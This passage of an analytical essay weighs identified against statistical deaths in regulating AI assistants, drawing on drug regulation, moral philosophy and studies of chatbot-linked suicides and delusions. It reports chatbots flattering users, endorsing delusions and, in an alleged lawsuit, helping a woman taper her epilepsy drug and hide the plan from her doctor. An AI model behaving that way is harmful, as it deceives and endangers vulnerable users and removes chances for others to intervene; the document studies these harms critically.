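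Many of the resulting clean-ups were very expensive for the harm they prevented. *How costly is “clean”?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999) estimated that most clean-ups in a sample of 150 sites would each prevent less than a tenth of one cancer case, at a cost of over $100 million per case prevented.

This is evidence of bias, but not of a bias towards identified victims. The EPA gave as much weight to risks facing people who might one day live near a site as to risks facing people who already did. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1997) gives the example of a $9.3 million clean-up to protect hypothetical children at a swamp. Even the actual residents were statistical victims, since nobody knew which of them would get cancer.

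Congress was also partly at fault. The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* explains that a 1986 law demanded permanent clean-ups to strict standards, because legislators feared that the Reagan administration would favour polluters. The programme also ranked sites by the risk to an individual, regardless of how many people were exposed. A book review from the Independent Institute gives an example of two invented sites that would each cost $200 million to clean. At one, 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, so we should expect one case. At the other, 40,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance, so we should expect four. The rule ranks the first site higher, so an EPA official who followed it would neglect scale even without any psychological bias.

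The equivalent question for drug regulators is whether fear of a visible disaster makes the FDA reject too many good drugs. Because of a misleading trial result, the agency can approve a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). By convention, researchers design trials so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing and a useful one has about an 80% chance.

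Suppose companies test 100 useful drugs and 100 useless ones in trials of that size. At the usual threshold, two or three useless drugs would pass and 20 useful ones would fail. If the FDA accepted a 25% chance of passing a useless drug, 25 of those would pass, but only about two of the useful ones would fail. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does:

Expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × chance it passes × harm of approving it) + (chance the drug is useful × chance it fails × harm of rejecting it)

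In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used a fuller version of this sum that also counts harm to people during the trial. They estimated the harms from American data on death and disability, then calculated the best threshold for 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual threshold, because missing a useful drug harms patients much more than taking a useless one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which makes the usual threshold too lenient.

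An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Researchers later applied the method to a hypothetical trial of a heart failure device, taking patients' preferences into account, and got 3.2%, close to the usual figure.

By this calculation, officials are too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others. If they mainly feared visible deaths, we might expect them to be too cautious about every disease. The 2.5% convention looks more like habit than fear, and Montazerhodjat and Lo trace such figures to quality control in manufacturing. But the threshold is only one part of the FDA's decision, and an official could be timid in other ways, such as by asking for another trial. The results also depend on how the researchers weighted each mistake. Their model adds up small benefits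 to many patients and compares the total with devastating harm to a few, so someone who rejects that kind of addition needn't accept its conclusion about the FDA.

Even the FDA's response to stories of suicidal patients is poor evidence of bias, because randomised trials supported its warning about antidepressants in young people. To show that identified victims sway regulators, researchers would need to compare decisions about similar risks when the press had and hadn't named the dead. They can't randomise real decisions, but they could give working regulators the same invented case file with and without a victim's story, which none of the experiments described here did.

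## Can it be right to give an identified death extra weight?

Even if psychologists had firmly established that people care more about identified victims, this would be a bias only if those victims deserved no extra weight, and some philosophers think they do. The dispute mixes three questions: whether it matters morally that we know who will die, whether a risk is worse when it is concentrated on a few people than when the same expected harm is spread over many, and whether small benefits to many people can ever outweigh a death. Someone could consistently think that knowing who will die is morally irrelevant and still refuse to trade a life for any number of saved hours.

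### Does it matter that we know who will die?

Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, imagines five women in danger. Without help, Alice will die, and so will one of the other four, though nobody knows which. A rescuer can save either Alice or whichever of the others would have died. One woman dies either way, so knowing Alice's name seems to give the rescuer no reason to favor her.

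Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, gives a reason to save Alice that applies only if there is no fact about which of the other four women would have died. This could be so if the death depended on a random process that rescuing the four would prevent. Saving Alice is then very good for one person, while saving the four only raises each of their chances of survival from 75% to 100%, so Hare thinks that, other things being equal, we should save Alice. Prevention may often meet this condition. Żuradzki suggests that after a mass vaccination there is no fact about who would have died without it.

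This reason can break a tie but not much more. Żuradzki notes that Hare also holds that we have a stronger obligation to help two statistical people than to help one identified person. The argument therefore would not support a regulator who let two unnamed users die to save a named one.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, denies that identification matters at all. In one of his examples, two prisoners are due to die by poison gas at noon, but a computer will save one of them, chosen at random, by closing the vent in his cell. An official unplugs the computer a minute early, and both men die. There is no fact about which of them would have lived, yet the official has done something as bad as killing one person. This example is persuasive against anyone who thinks statistical deaths are less real, but it is less damaging to Hare, who never said that they were.

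Żuradzki describes the same disagreement over whether money for HIV in Africa should go to prevention or to people who are already ill. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued for whatever saves more people, on the grounds that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". In a 2015 volume on identified and statistical lives edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, the philosopher Johann Frick replied that there are moral reasons to put the sick first even if fewer people survive overall.

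None of these arguments supports giving extra weight to somebody who has already died. They are about whom to rescue, and nobody can rescue a teenager whose death led to a lawsuit. When a developer considers a new safeguard after his death, the people it would save are statistical, however well the public knows his story. His case is evidence about how the product can fail. By contrast, a user who is describing a suicide plan to the assistant tonight is identifiable, and someone could still help her.

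### Is a concentrated risk worse?

Alice is also in more danger than the other women. Without help she will certainly die, while each of the others has a 25% chance of dying. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, thinks this matters morally, whether or not we know her name. Fairness gives us a reason to help the person with the worst chances. If there were 100 other women who each had a 1% risk of dying, the reason to save Alice would be even stronger.

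One objection, which Żuradzki takes from Hare, is that people want to live, and a chance of living has no separate value to someone who dies anyway. Another is that fairness can favour the unidentified. Suppose five men will all die unless someone helps, and a rescuer can either save Anthony for certain or save one of the other four, with no way of knowing which. If chances are a good to share out fairly, it seems better to give four men a 25% chance each than to give Anthony a 100% chance. Żuradzki treats this as a failure of the principle, which was supposed to justify favouring identified people. But it could equally show that concentration matters rather than identification. Daniels concludes only that reasonable people can disagree.

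Frick's theory, set out in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), gives concentration a more definite role. It builds on T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, which holds that right actions are those we could justify to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Frick asks whether an action can be justified to each person given their prospects beforehand. Żuradzki illustrates this with a case in which a million children will all die of a virus unless a minister chooses a vaccine for them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a leg paralysed for life. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.

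If the minister chooses the riskier vaccine, about 1,000 children will die. Yet a parent deciding for a single child could sensibly prefer that vaccine to certain paralysis. By Frick's test, no child has grounds for complaint beforehand, so the minister may use the riskier vaccine.

Now suppose the riskier vaccine fails only in 1,000 children with a particular gene, and doctors know who they are. The number of deaths is the same, but each of those children faces certain death, and nobody else has a complaint nearly as strong. Frick's test now favours the vaccine that paralyses. Frick doesn't treat the test as the only moral rule, and accepts that enough statistical deaths could outweigh the complaint of one identified person.

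The hardest version for Frick is one in which the gene determines who will die but nobody has tested the children. He thinks the minister should reason as if the children were already known if the test is simple and costs almost nothing, and as if their fate were random if it is extremely expensive. Żuradzki objects that right and wrong then depend on technical progress and on how keen an official is to find things out. That seems less strange given that a minister who could learn for almost nothing which children a vaccine would kill, and preferred not to know, would surely be at fault.

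For an assistant, the equivalent question is how easily its developer can tell which users are in danger. If detection is easy and reliable, the developer can't defend a risk to people in crisis by citing the average user's prospects. Identifying the users at risk is also useful even if nobody is given extra weight. The minister in the example has to pick one vaccine for every child, but a developer can sometimes treat users differently, as neurologists did with natalizumab patients once a blood test could sort them by risk.

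### Somebody will lose badly, whoever it is

If each of a million children faces a 0.1% risk of death, the chance that none of them dies is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is effectively zero. In *Risking Life and Limb*, a chapter in the 2015 volume, Otsuka argues that we should discount a complaint by the chance that *someone* suffers the harm, not by each person's own chance. Some child will die so that the others can keep the use of both legs, and not knowing which child it will be does not weaken the complaint.

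This reply is hard to dismiss when a product has a billion users. A one in ten million risk of death sounds negligible to each user, but the developer can expect 100 deaths.

But judging strictly by outcomes would forbid far too much. Żuradzki points out that we vaccinate newborns against some serious but non-fatal diseases, and accept a remote chance that the vaccine will kill. If we can't add up the benefits, and if one death counts in full no matter how unlikely it was for each child, then such a programme is wrong, and so is almost anything else that people do on a large scale.

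*Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016) defends doing what is in everyone's expected interests. A doctor may give a child an injection that is in that child's expected interests, and a vaccination campaign can consist of a million such injections. It would be odd for the campaign to be wrong if each injection is right.

Some contractualists are still unconvinced. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging by prospects has far-reaching implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging by outcomes. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a third option, in which a complaint is weaker if the risk was objectively small, but not just because nobody knew whom it would strike. By that standard, a child with the fatal gene has a full complaint even if no test for it exists. Some users of assistants may be like that child, since whether a person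 is already suicidal is a fact about them even if the developer doesn't know it.

### Adding up small benefits

Scanlon imagines that Jones has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks, but waiting won't make the injury worse. Rescuers can either cut the broadcast for 15 minutes to free him now or leave him there for up to an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. Bertram (2006) quoted the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup* and doubted that it matched most people's moral convictions.

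Norcross defends *full aggregation*, the view that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. He argues that one death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than a larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken and sprained ankles down to mild headaches. If "less bad than" carries over from each step to the next, one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches.

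To avoid this conclusion, we have to reject one of the comparisons that lead to it or deny that together they imply it, and both options are uncomfortable. Someone who rejects the first comparison has to say that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

Norcross adds that most of us already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, but few people think the government is obliged to impose one. This example is weaker than it looks, because drivers mostly share both the risk and the convenience. Someone who judges a policy by each person's prospects can therefore accept faster roads without adding up benefits across people. But Norcross is right that the deaths of pedestrians, and of people who never go near a car but die from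 the extra exhaust fumes, need some other justification.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) defends a position between Scanlon's treatment of Jones and full aggregation. It develops the view in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014). On this position, we may add up people's claims, but only those that are serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The test is whether a person who cared about themselves as much as morality permits could meet their own claim instead of a stranger's stronger one. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own resources to prevent that instead of saving a stranger's life. Paraplegia therefore counts, and preventing enough cases of it can take priority over preventing a death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a mild headache, so headaches don't count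 against a death, however many there are.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, most of them philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Of these, 63.9% agreed that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that headaches never could. Another 31.2% would save the life in both comparisons, and only 4.1% thought that enough cases of either harm could outweigh it. The sample is unrepresentative. But the public reacted similarly in 1990, with outrage, when officials setting priorities for Oregon's Medicaid programme, which pays for poor people's health care, recommended on grounds of cost-effectiveness that capping teeth should take precedence over treating life-threatening appendicitis.

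The main difficulty for Voorhoeve is that the right choice can depend on an option nobody takes, which critics find perverse. Suppose a severed finger is serious enough to count against paraplegia but not against death. If we can either save a thousand people from paraplegia or save a billion people from losing a finger, we should save the fingers. But if we could instead save one person from death, the fingers no longer count, so we should prevent the paraplegias, even though the person facing death still dies.

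Voorhoeve answers with an analogy. You may keep your spare room empty even though an asylum seeker needs it. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may still break the promise to house the asylum seeker. The promise changes what you may do even if you don't keep it, so such dependence isn't absurd in itself, though it would be awkward for a regulator comparing several safeguards at once. Mann's *The relevance view* defends this kind of approach against Patrick Tomlin's related charge that it violates plausible requirements of consistency.

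### An hour each for ten million people

Suppose an assistant saves ten million people an hour of paperwork each, and one person dies who would otherwise have lived another 50 years. Those 50 years are about 438,000 hours, or 2.6 minutes for each of the ten million. Under full aggregation, the benefit therefore outweighs the death if an hour saved is worth more than 2.6 minutes of extra life. An hour saved is worth less than an extra hour of life, because people would have been alive during the paperwork anyway, but 2.6 minutes is a low threshold. Norcross would have to accept the death unless the saved time was nearly worthless.

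Under Voorhoeve's test, hours saved don't count when weighed against a death, even if there are ten billion of them, because nobody may let a stranger die to save themselves an hour. Scanlon's reasoning about Jones leads to the same answer.

If everyone shares the risk equally, Frick's test allows the trade. Each person gains an hour and takes on a one in ten million risk of death, which shortens their life by the same 2.6 minutes on average. Most people would accept that. But if the death will fall on one of 1,000 users who are already in crisis, and the developer could easily find out who they are, each of them gains an hour and loses an average of 438 hours, or about 18 days. Any of them could reasonably refuse. The totals haven't changed, so the trade is still justified under full aggregation.

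Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses individual gambles to argue for adding up harms across people. The first premise is that it is better for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of death than for each to have a 24-hour headache. The second is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people to run that risk, which would kill about five of them. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. Frick's supporters can resist the second premise. If we know in advance who the one person is, he faces certain death and can object to it in a way that none of the five million can.

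Whether the saved hours count also depends on what people do with them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected to Voorhoeve that public health systems treat minor ailments while other patients still have life-threatening ones. Part of the reply was that minor ailments sometimes become serious, as when a cold turns into a lung infection, and that these rare serious cases do count. Similarly, the ten million might include a few people who got to hospital sooner because an assistant explained their symptoms. A developer who accepts this view should look for those few and leave everyone else's saved time out of the comparison.

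### A thousand people spared severe depression

Suppose instead that the assistant spares each of a thousand people one year of severe depression, and that one person who would have lived another 50 years still dies. If a year of severe depression is half as good as a healthy one, the thousand people gain 500 QALYs and the person who dies loses 50. Full aggregation again favours the assistant, by ten to one.

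Voorhoeve's test is harder to apply here. Someone facing a year of severe depression could probably permissibly spend their savings on preventing it instead of on saving a stranger's life, since the illness can take away most of what makes a year worth living, but the case is less clear than lifelong paraplegia. If claims to be spared such a year do count against a death, a thousand of them could plausibly outweigh one death. Claims to a fortnight of better mood wouldn't count at all. For a developer who reasons this way, evidence about how much each person benefits matters more than the number of users, because no number can make up for a benefit that is too small.

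A strict comparison of one person with one person would still favour preventing the death, because dying is worse than a year of depression. Scanlon's position was less strict than the Jones case suggests, and Voorhoeve includes him among those who let lesser harms add up if they are serious enough.

It also matters who runs the risk. If the thousand people are the ones at risk, each gets a year free of severe depression in exchange for a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, which shortens life by 18 days on average. Many people, though not all, would think that worthwhile. If the person who dies is outside the group, they get none of the benefit.

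### Causing harm, consent and children

Another reason to give a death extra weight is that the product may have caused it, and this reason applies even if no one can name the victim. Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, because serious physical harm interferes with almost anything a person might want to do. A chatbot helps to cause harm if it encourages a user to die, whereas missing the signs of despair is a failure to prevent harm.

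Norcross grants for the sake of argument that killing is worse than letting die, but denies that it can be infinitely worse. Otherwise it would be worse to kill one person than to let everybody die, including that person. A finite difference can still change the answer. If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, each saved hour has to be worth 26 minutes of life instead of 2.6, and that is no longer obvious.

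Consent matters because people who knowingly accept a risk have less to complain about. Norcross doubts that road users have consented in any useful sense, since many can't buy food or see a doctor without travelling by road. Most users of assistants have a freer choice than road users, although someone who can't afford a therapist may not feel that they do. To consent, users would also need to know roughly how large the risk is.

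A victim's share in the benefit is a weaker justification than it first appears. As Norcross points out, curing a woman's headache first wouldn't make us feel better about killing her to relieve other people's headaches. Similarly, an hour saved last month doesn't make up for dying. Sharing in the benefit helps justify a death mainly when it made the risk worth taking beforehand. For that, the benefit has to be large compared with the person's own risk, which may be far above average.

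Even when a risk was worth taking, the people it harms may be owed compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that if we judge policies only by the chances of benefit and harm people face beforehand, we can't explain why the victims should be compensated, as most people think they should. A developer could therefore be right to release an assistant and still owe something to the families of those it kills.

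Nearly every argument for accepting a risk is weaker when children bear it. Norcross observes that many children who die on the roads had no say in whether to travel, and that they can't vote for lower speed limits. Their parents' agreement is a poor substitute for their own. We would hardly feel better about killing a child to cure headaches if the parents had agreed to a lottery. Adults may take risks partly because they can judge them for themselves. A company that knows a user is 14, or could easily find out, has to do some of that judging for the child. It owes this to every 14-year-old who uses the product, including those who are never named in the news.

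## How many deaths can be attributed to assistants?

Even if assistants had no effect on anybody's risk of suicide, about 108,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year, or almost 300 a day. This estimate applies the worldwide rate of about 9 in every 100,000 people, based on the more than 720,000 annual suicides reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*.

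Altman made a similar estimate in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, reported in *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025). He reasoned that about 15,000 people take their own lives each week, so if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 may have talked to it first. Neither number measures ChatGPT's effect on people, and the same calculation would work for any product that a tenth of the world uses. Altman added, "We probably didn't save their lives", which is true by definition, because he was counting only people who died. The 1,500 would include any users whom ChatGPT pushed towards suicide as well as those who would have died anyway, and would leave out anyone it saved.

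The figure of 108,000 is rough. The American suicide rate was 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, and at that rate about 170,000 of 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year. Users may also be at higher risk than non-users, since people with suicidal thoughts often turn to chatbots for support, as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes.

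A 1% change in users' suicide risk would mean about 1,000 more or fewer deaths a year. We can't detect an effect of that size by subtracting expected deaths from actual ones, because the expected number is uncertain by tens of thousands. Suicide rates also change for other reasons. The American rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, which is an average of nearly 2% a year.

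Lists of cases don't show whether assistants raise or lower the total number of deaths. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) counted seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions. All seven claims could be true even if assistants prevented more deaths than they caused.

### What 185 reports of harm can establish

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. Between August 2025 and February 2026 it collected accounts through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians read each account in pairs and found signs of delusions in 102. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed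 the belief. Thirty-nine accounts included a hospital admission, and four included a death by suicide.

These people came forward because they believed a chatbot had done harm. Someone a chatbot had talked out of suicide would have had no reason to fill in the form, and most people who suffered harm have probably never heard of it. Nobody verified the diagnoses. Morrin and colleagues therefore say that the reports can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it, and they describe the work as preliminary signal detection (in drug safety, a signal is a reason to investigate).

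The clinicians thought that 45% of the accounts suggested a first episode of mental illness. This matters because the lawsuits in Fortune's count allege that ChatGPT harmed even people with no earlier mental health problems. Some of the people in the accounts may well have been healthy before, but the 45% is weak evidence of how many. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, and among people reporting on themselves, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis. The clinicians also often disagreed about which cases were first episodes. Their agreement score was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

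Only 86 accounts included a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. It also let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations that month. Drug regulators would want to investigate a cluster of reports that followed a change in a product. But more people were using chatbots by then, and because the form opened only that August, people may have been more likely to report recent events than older ones.

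### Psychiatric records from Denmark

Olsen and colleagues looked for harm in hospital records, which don't depend on anyone deciding to report it. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings in the notes of 53,974 patients who had used psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The terms appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Of the 38, the main problem was delusions for 11 and suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six. The published categories of harm don't include deaths.

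The 38 cases are 0.07% of the 53,974 patients, but that figure doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot, because many of the patients may never have used one and staff didn't routinely ask. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. The 38 cases are 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, but that is probably much too high an estimate of the risk, because a psychiatrist has more reason to record a disturbing conversation than an ordinary one. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as making sense of their symptoms or easing loneliness.

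Østergaard argues that people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be cautious about chatbots, but says the study doesn't establish a direct causal link. He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to staff becoming more aware of the technology. Others have described the results less carefully. *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, a blog post by the researcher Reiter, says chatbot use "caused harm" in the 38 cases and that the study covered 1.5 million people, roughly the population of the whole region. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, goes further, saying chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health "and even suicides".

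A similar study in London may give a better denominator. The South London and Maudsley mental health trust has a project to find out from anonymised records which patients use chatbots and how. The researchers will also review records of people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use is linked to their symptoms.

### News stories, case reports and the missing duty to report

Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from journalists. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News and found 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. Thirty-five of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome described a suicide. Several articles could cover the same death, so this is not a count of suicides.

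The articles contained little of the information a drug regulator would want. Thirty-four of the 61 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and one relied on police or medical records. More than half of the 71 didn't report whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four explicitly mentioned another possible explanation. Among the articles where Chung and colleagues could tell whether legal action was mentioned, nearly all referred to a lawsuit. Litigation gives reporters documents and a family willing to talk, so cases without a lawyer are less likely to become news.

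Doctors' published case reports usually give more medical detail. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians describe a patient whose delusions a chatbot had supported. They concluded that the chatbot was one of several factors in the illness and not the primary cause. A newspaper could accurately have reported the same case as psychosis linked to a chatbot. Case reports can suggest how a chatbot might make someone worse, but *The Parallel Consultation* points out that they can't establish that it did.

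Countries such as Britain require companies to report harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices, but Reiter found no comparable requirement for chatbots. Volunteers run incident databases, but coverage is very uneven because most people don't know the databases exist. In October 2025, a Psychiatric Times article reported no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms, and Morrin and colleagues still had no surveillance data in 2026. Chatbot companies hold the conversations and complaints, and treat them as commercially sensitive.

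A duty to report would help, but it would have to define what to report. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a definition that covers any unintended harm following interaction with a chatbot or other digital system. Like adverse event reports for drugs, it doesn't assume a cause. A company might receive very many reports under that definition, since about 1.2 million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, according to The Daily Aus. Most of the reported deaths would probably be coincidental, and the reports would be useful mainly for spotting unusual patterns, such as a jump after an update.

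### Looking for an effect across a whole population

To find out whether assistants raise or lower the number of suicides, researchers would have to compare deaths among people or places that use them to different degrees. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

An analysis of 988, the American crisis hotline number, gives an idea of what a study of assistants' effect on deaths would involve. Suicides among young adults have fallen since the number launched in July 2022. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports that they fell most in the states where use of the hotline grew most. The comparison between states is important because OpenAI released ChatGPT only four months after the launch, so someone looking only at the national trend could as easily credit ChatGPT with the fall. Even with the comparison, the hotline may not be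 the whole explanation, since states that promoted it heavily may also have improved other services.

Suicides among young American adults fell, which would be hard to explain if assistants had doubled the rate in that group. But a small effect could easily go unnoticed. In a state with 1,000 suicides a year, a 1% change is ten deaths, while chance alone can move the total by about 60 in either direction. Researchers would need data from many places over several years, and comparing those places would be difficult because the ones where people took up assistants early probably also differ from the rest in age and income.

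There is more research on depression, but it can't settle the question either. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* found that people who used AI more had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. AI might make people depressed, or depressed people might turn to it more. Drug researchers call the second possibility *confounding by indication*. People who take a medicine are often sicker than those who don't, so even a good medicine can look harmful. Researchers who followed 3,109 American adults found no significant link between frequent AI use and later depression, although only about one in six of the original participants returned for the follow-up.

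*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If even a small fraction of those answers are accurate, chatbots have often behaved dangerously. But respondents may have meant anything from an explicit suggestion to a clumsy reply, and the figure doesn't show how many acted on the encouragement.

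### How experts judge a single death

When a drug is suspected of causing harm, drug-safety experts ask whether the harm began soon enough after the patient took it, whether something else could explain the harm, whether the dose was large, and whether there is a plausible way for the drug to cause it. Doctors can sometimes stop the drug and see whether the symptoms go away, but they can't do this after a death. Experts also compare the number of cases with the number they would expect without the drug.

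Using ChatGPT shortly before a suicide is weak evidence that it contributed to the death. Weekly users open ChatGPT at least once every seven days, so if use and death were unrelated, at least one in seven of the 108,000 weekly users who die by suicide each year, or more than 15,000 people, would have used it in their last 24 hours. It is also hard to say when the exposure began. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single tipping point.

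People who die by suicide have usually had other serious problems, so there are nearly always other possible causes. *Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, argues that experts understand suicide too poorly for anyone to blame a chatbot. It cites a review in which about half of those who died had denied any suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt confident claims about any one death, including claims that a chatbot played no part. Researchers can still measure an average effect without understanding individual deaths, as they did in the antidepressant trials.

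The expected rate matters most, because it tells us how likely it is that the exposure was to blame in a typical case:

Share of exposed people's deaths due to the exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

If assistants raise the risk of suicide by 1%, only about 1% of users' suicides are due to them. If some kind of conversation doubles the risk, half of the suicides that follow it are due to it, and if it multiplies the risk by ten, 90% are. These figures assume that the same kind of conversation doesn't also prevent suicides. So an assistant could be the likely cause of one user's death while barely changing the average user's risk.

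Chat logs help because they show what kind of conversation a person had. A pharmacist's record might show that a patient collected 30 pills, but a chat log records every message and when it was sent. It can show whether a user was already planning to die before the assistant said anything harmful, and whether the assistant urged them to get help or to keep their plans secret. Investigators can then examine the risk to people who had similar conversations, rather than to all users.

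Nobody yet knows what that risk is, because the logs that become public mostly belong to people who came to harm. If a disturbing exchange appears in the logs of ten users who died, we need to know whether it also appears in the logs of 100 similar people who lived, or of 100,000. UCSF (2026) describes a study that may help, in which researchers are looking for markers of an acute crisis in patients' chat logs. Logs also leave out what the person said to others, and people can quote them selectively. PolitiFact reports, for example, that OpenAI and the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, draw opposite conclusions from his logs.

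### A schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Altman over her death. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) sets out the allegations. Wan was taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. Amazon had told her it was eliminating her job, and she worried the drug was affecting her speech in interviews. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, alledgedly drew up a plan to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days, starting on 16 January. It allegedly advised her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment on 29 January. She declined a blood test that would have measured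 the drug, and ChatGPT praised the decision. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as *sudden unexpected death in epilepsy* (SUDEP), a sudden death for which doctors find no cause other than epilepsy.

No court has tested these claims. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The table shows how the drug-safety questions apply.

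| Question | Evidence so far | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | She died about four weeks after the alleged plan began | Whether her seizures became more frequent as the dose fell |
| Dose | Lamotrigine in her blood after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14 | How closely she followed the schedule |
| Mechanism | The FDA label warns that stopping abruptly may cause more seizures | Whether a 25-day reduction carries a similar danger |
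| Other causes | The medical examiner found SUDEP | Whether it would have happened on her full dose |
| Expected rate | None in the reported allegations | How often similar patients die within four weeks, with and without the drug |

The alleged pathway has two links, and both are easier to examine than in a suicide. The first is between the lower dose and her death. Doctors know what lamotrigine does, a laboratory measured how little was left in her blood, and researchers could use patient records to estimate how much stopping it raises the risk of SUDEP. The second is between ChatGPT and the lower dose. If the log contains a dosing schedule and her blood level fits it, there is much less to infer about her state of mind than after a suicide.

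Neither link is certain. The label recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so the alleged schedule was slower than the minimum. The more serious problem may be that Wan, who had severe epilepsy, was stopping the drug without her doctor's knowledge. Doctors considered the plan unsafe and said it could trigger seizures, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Wan also sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, sometimes late into the night, and lack of sleep can itself bring on seizures.

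We also have to ask what she would have done without the assistant. She had her own reason to want to stop, so she might have stopped even if ChatGPT had refused to help, perhaps more suddenly. Or she might have raised her worry about her speech at the appointment, and her doctor could have discussed another drug. The alleged advice to hide the plan matters because it would have removed the most likely opportunity for someone to intervene, and it is hard to think of any benefit to her that could justify it.

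Other deaths may happen in a similar way. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, allege he died of an accidental overdose after ChatGPT recommended a combination of drugs without warning him of the danger. Estimates based on suicides leave out such deaths, which may also be harder to notice. Relatives may discover a chatbot's part in a suicide when they search the person's phone for an explanation. But when someone with severe epilepsy dies of SUDEP, the illness already seems to explain the death, much as old age seemed to explain the heart attacks of people taking rofecoxib.

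## How large are the benefits, and how can they be measured?

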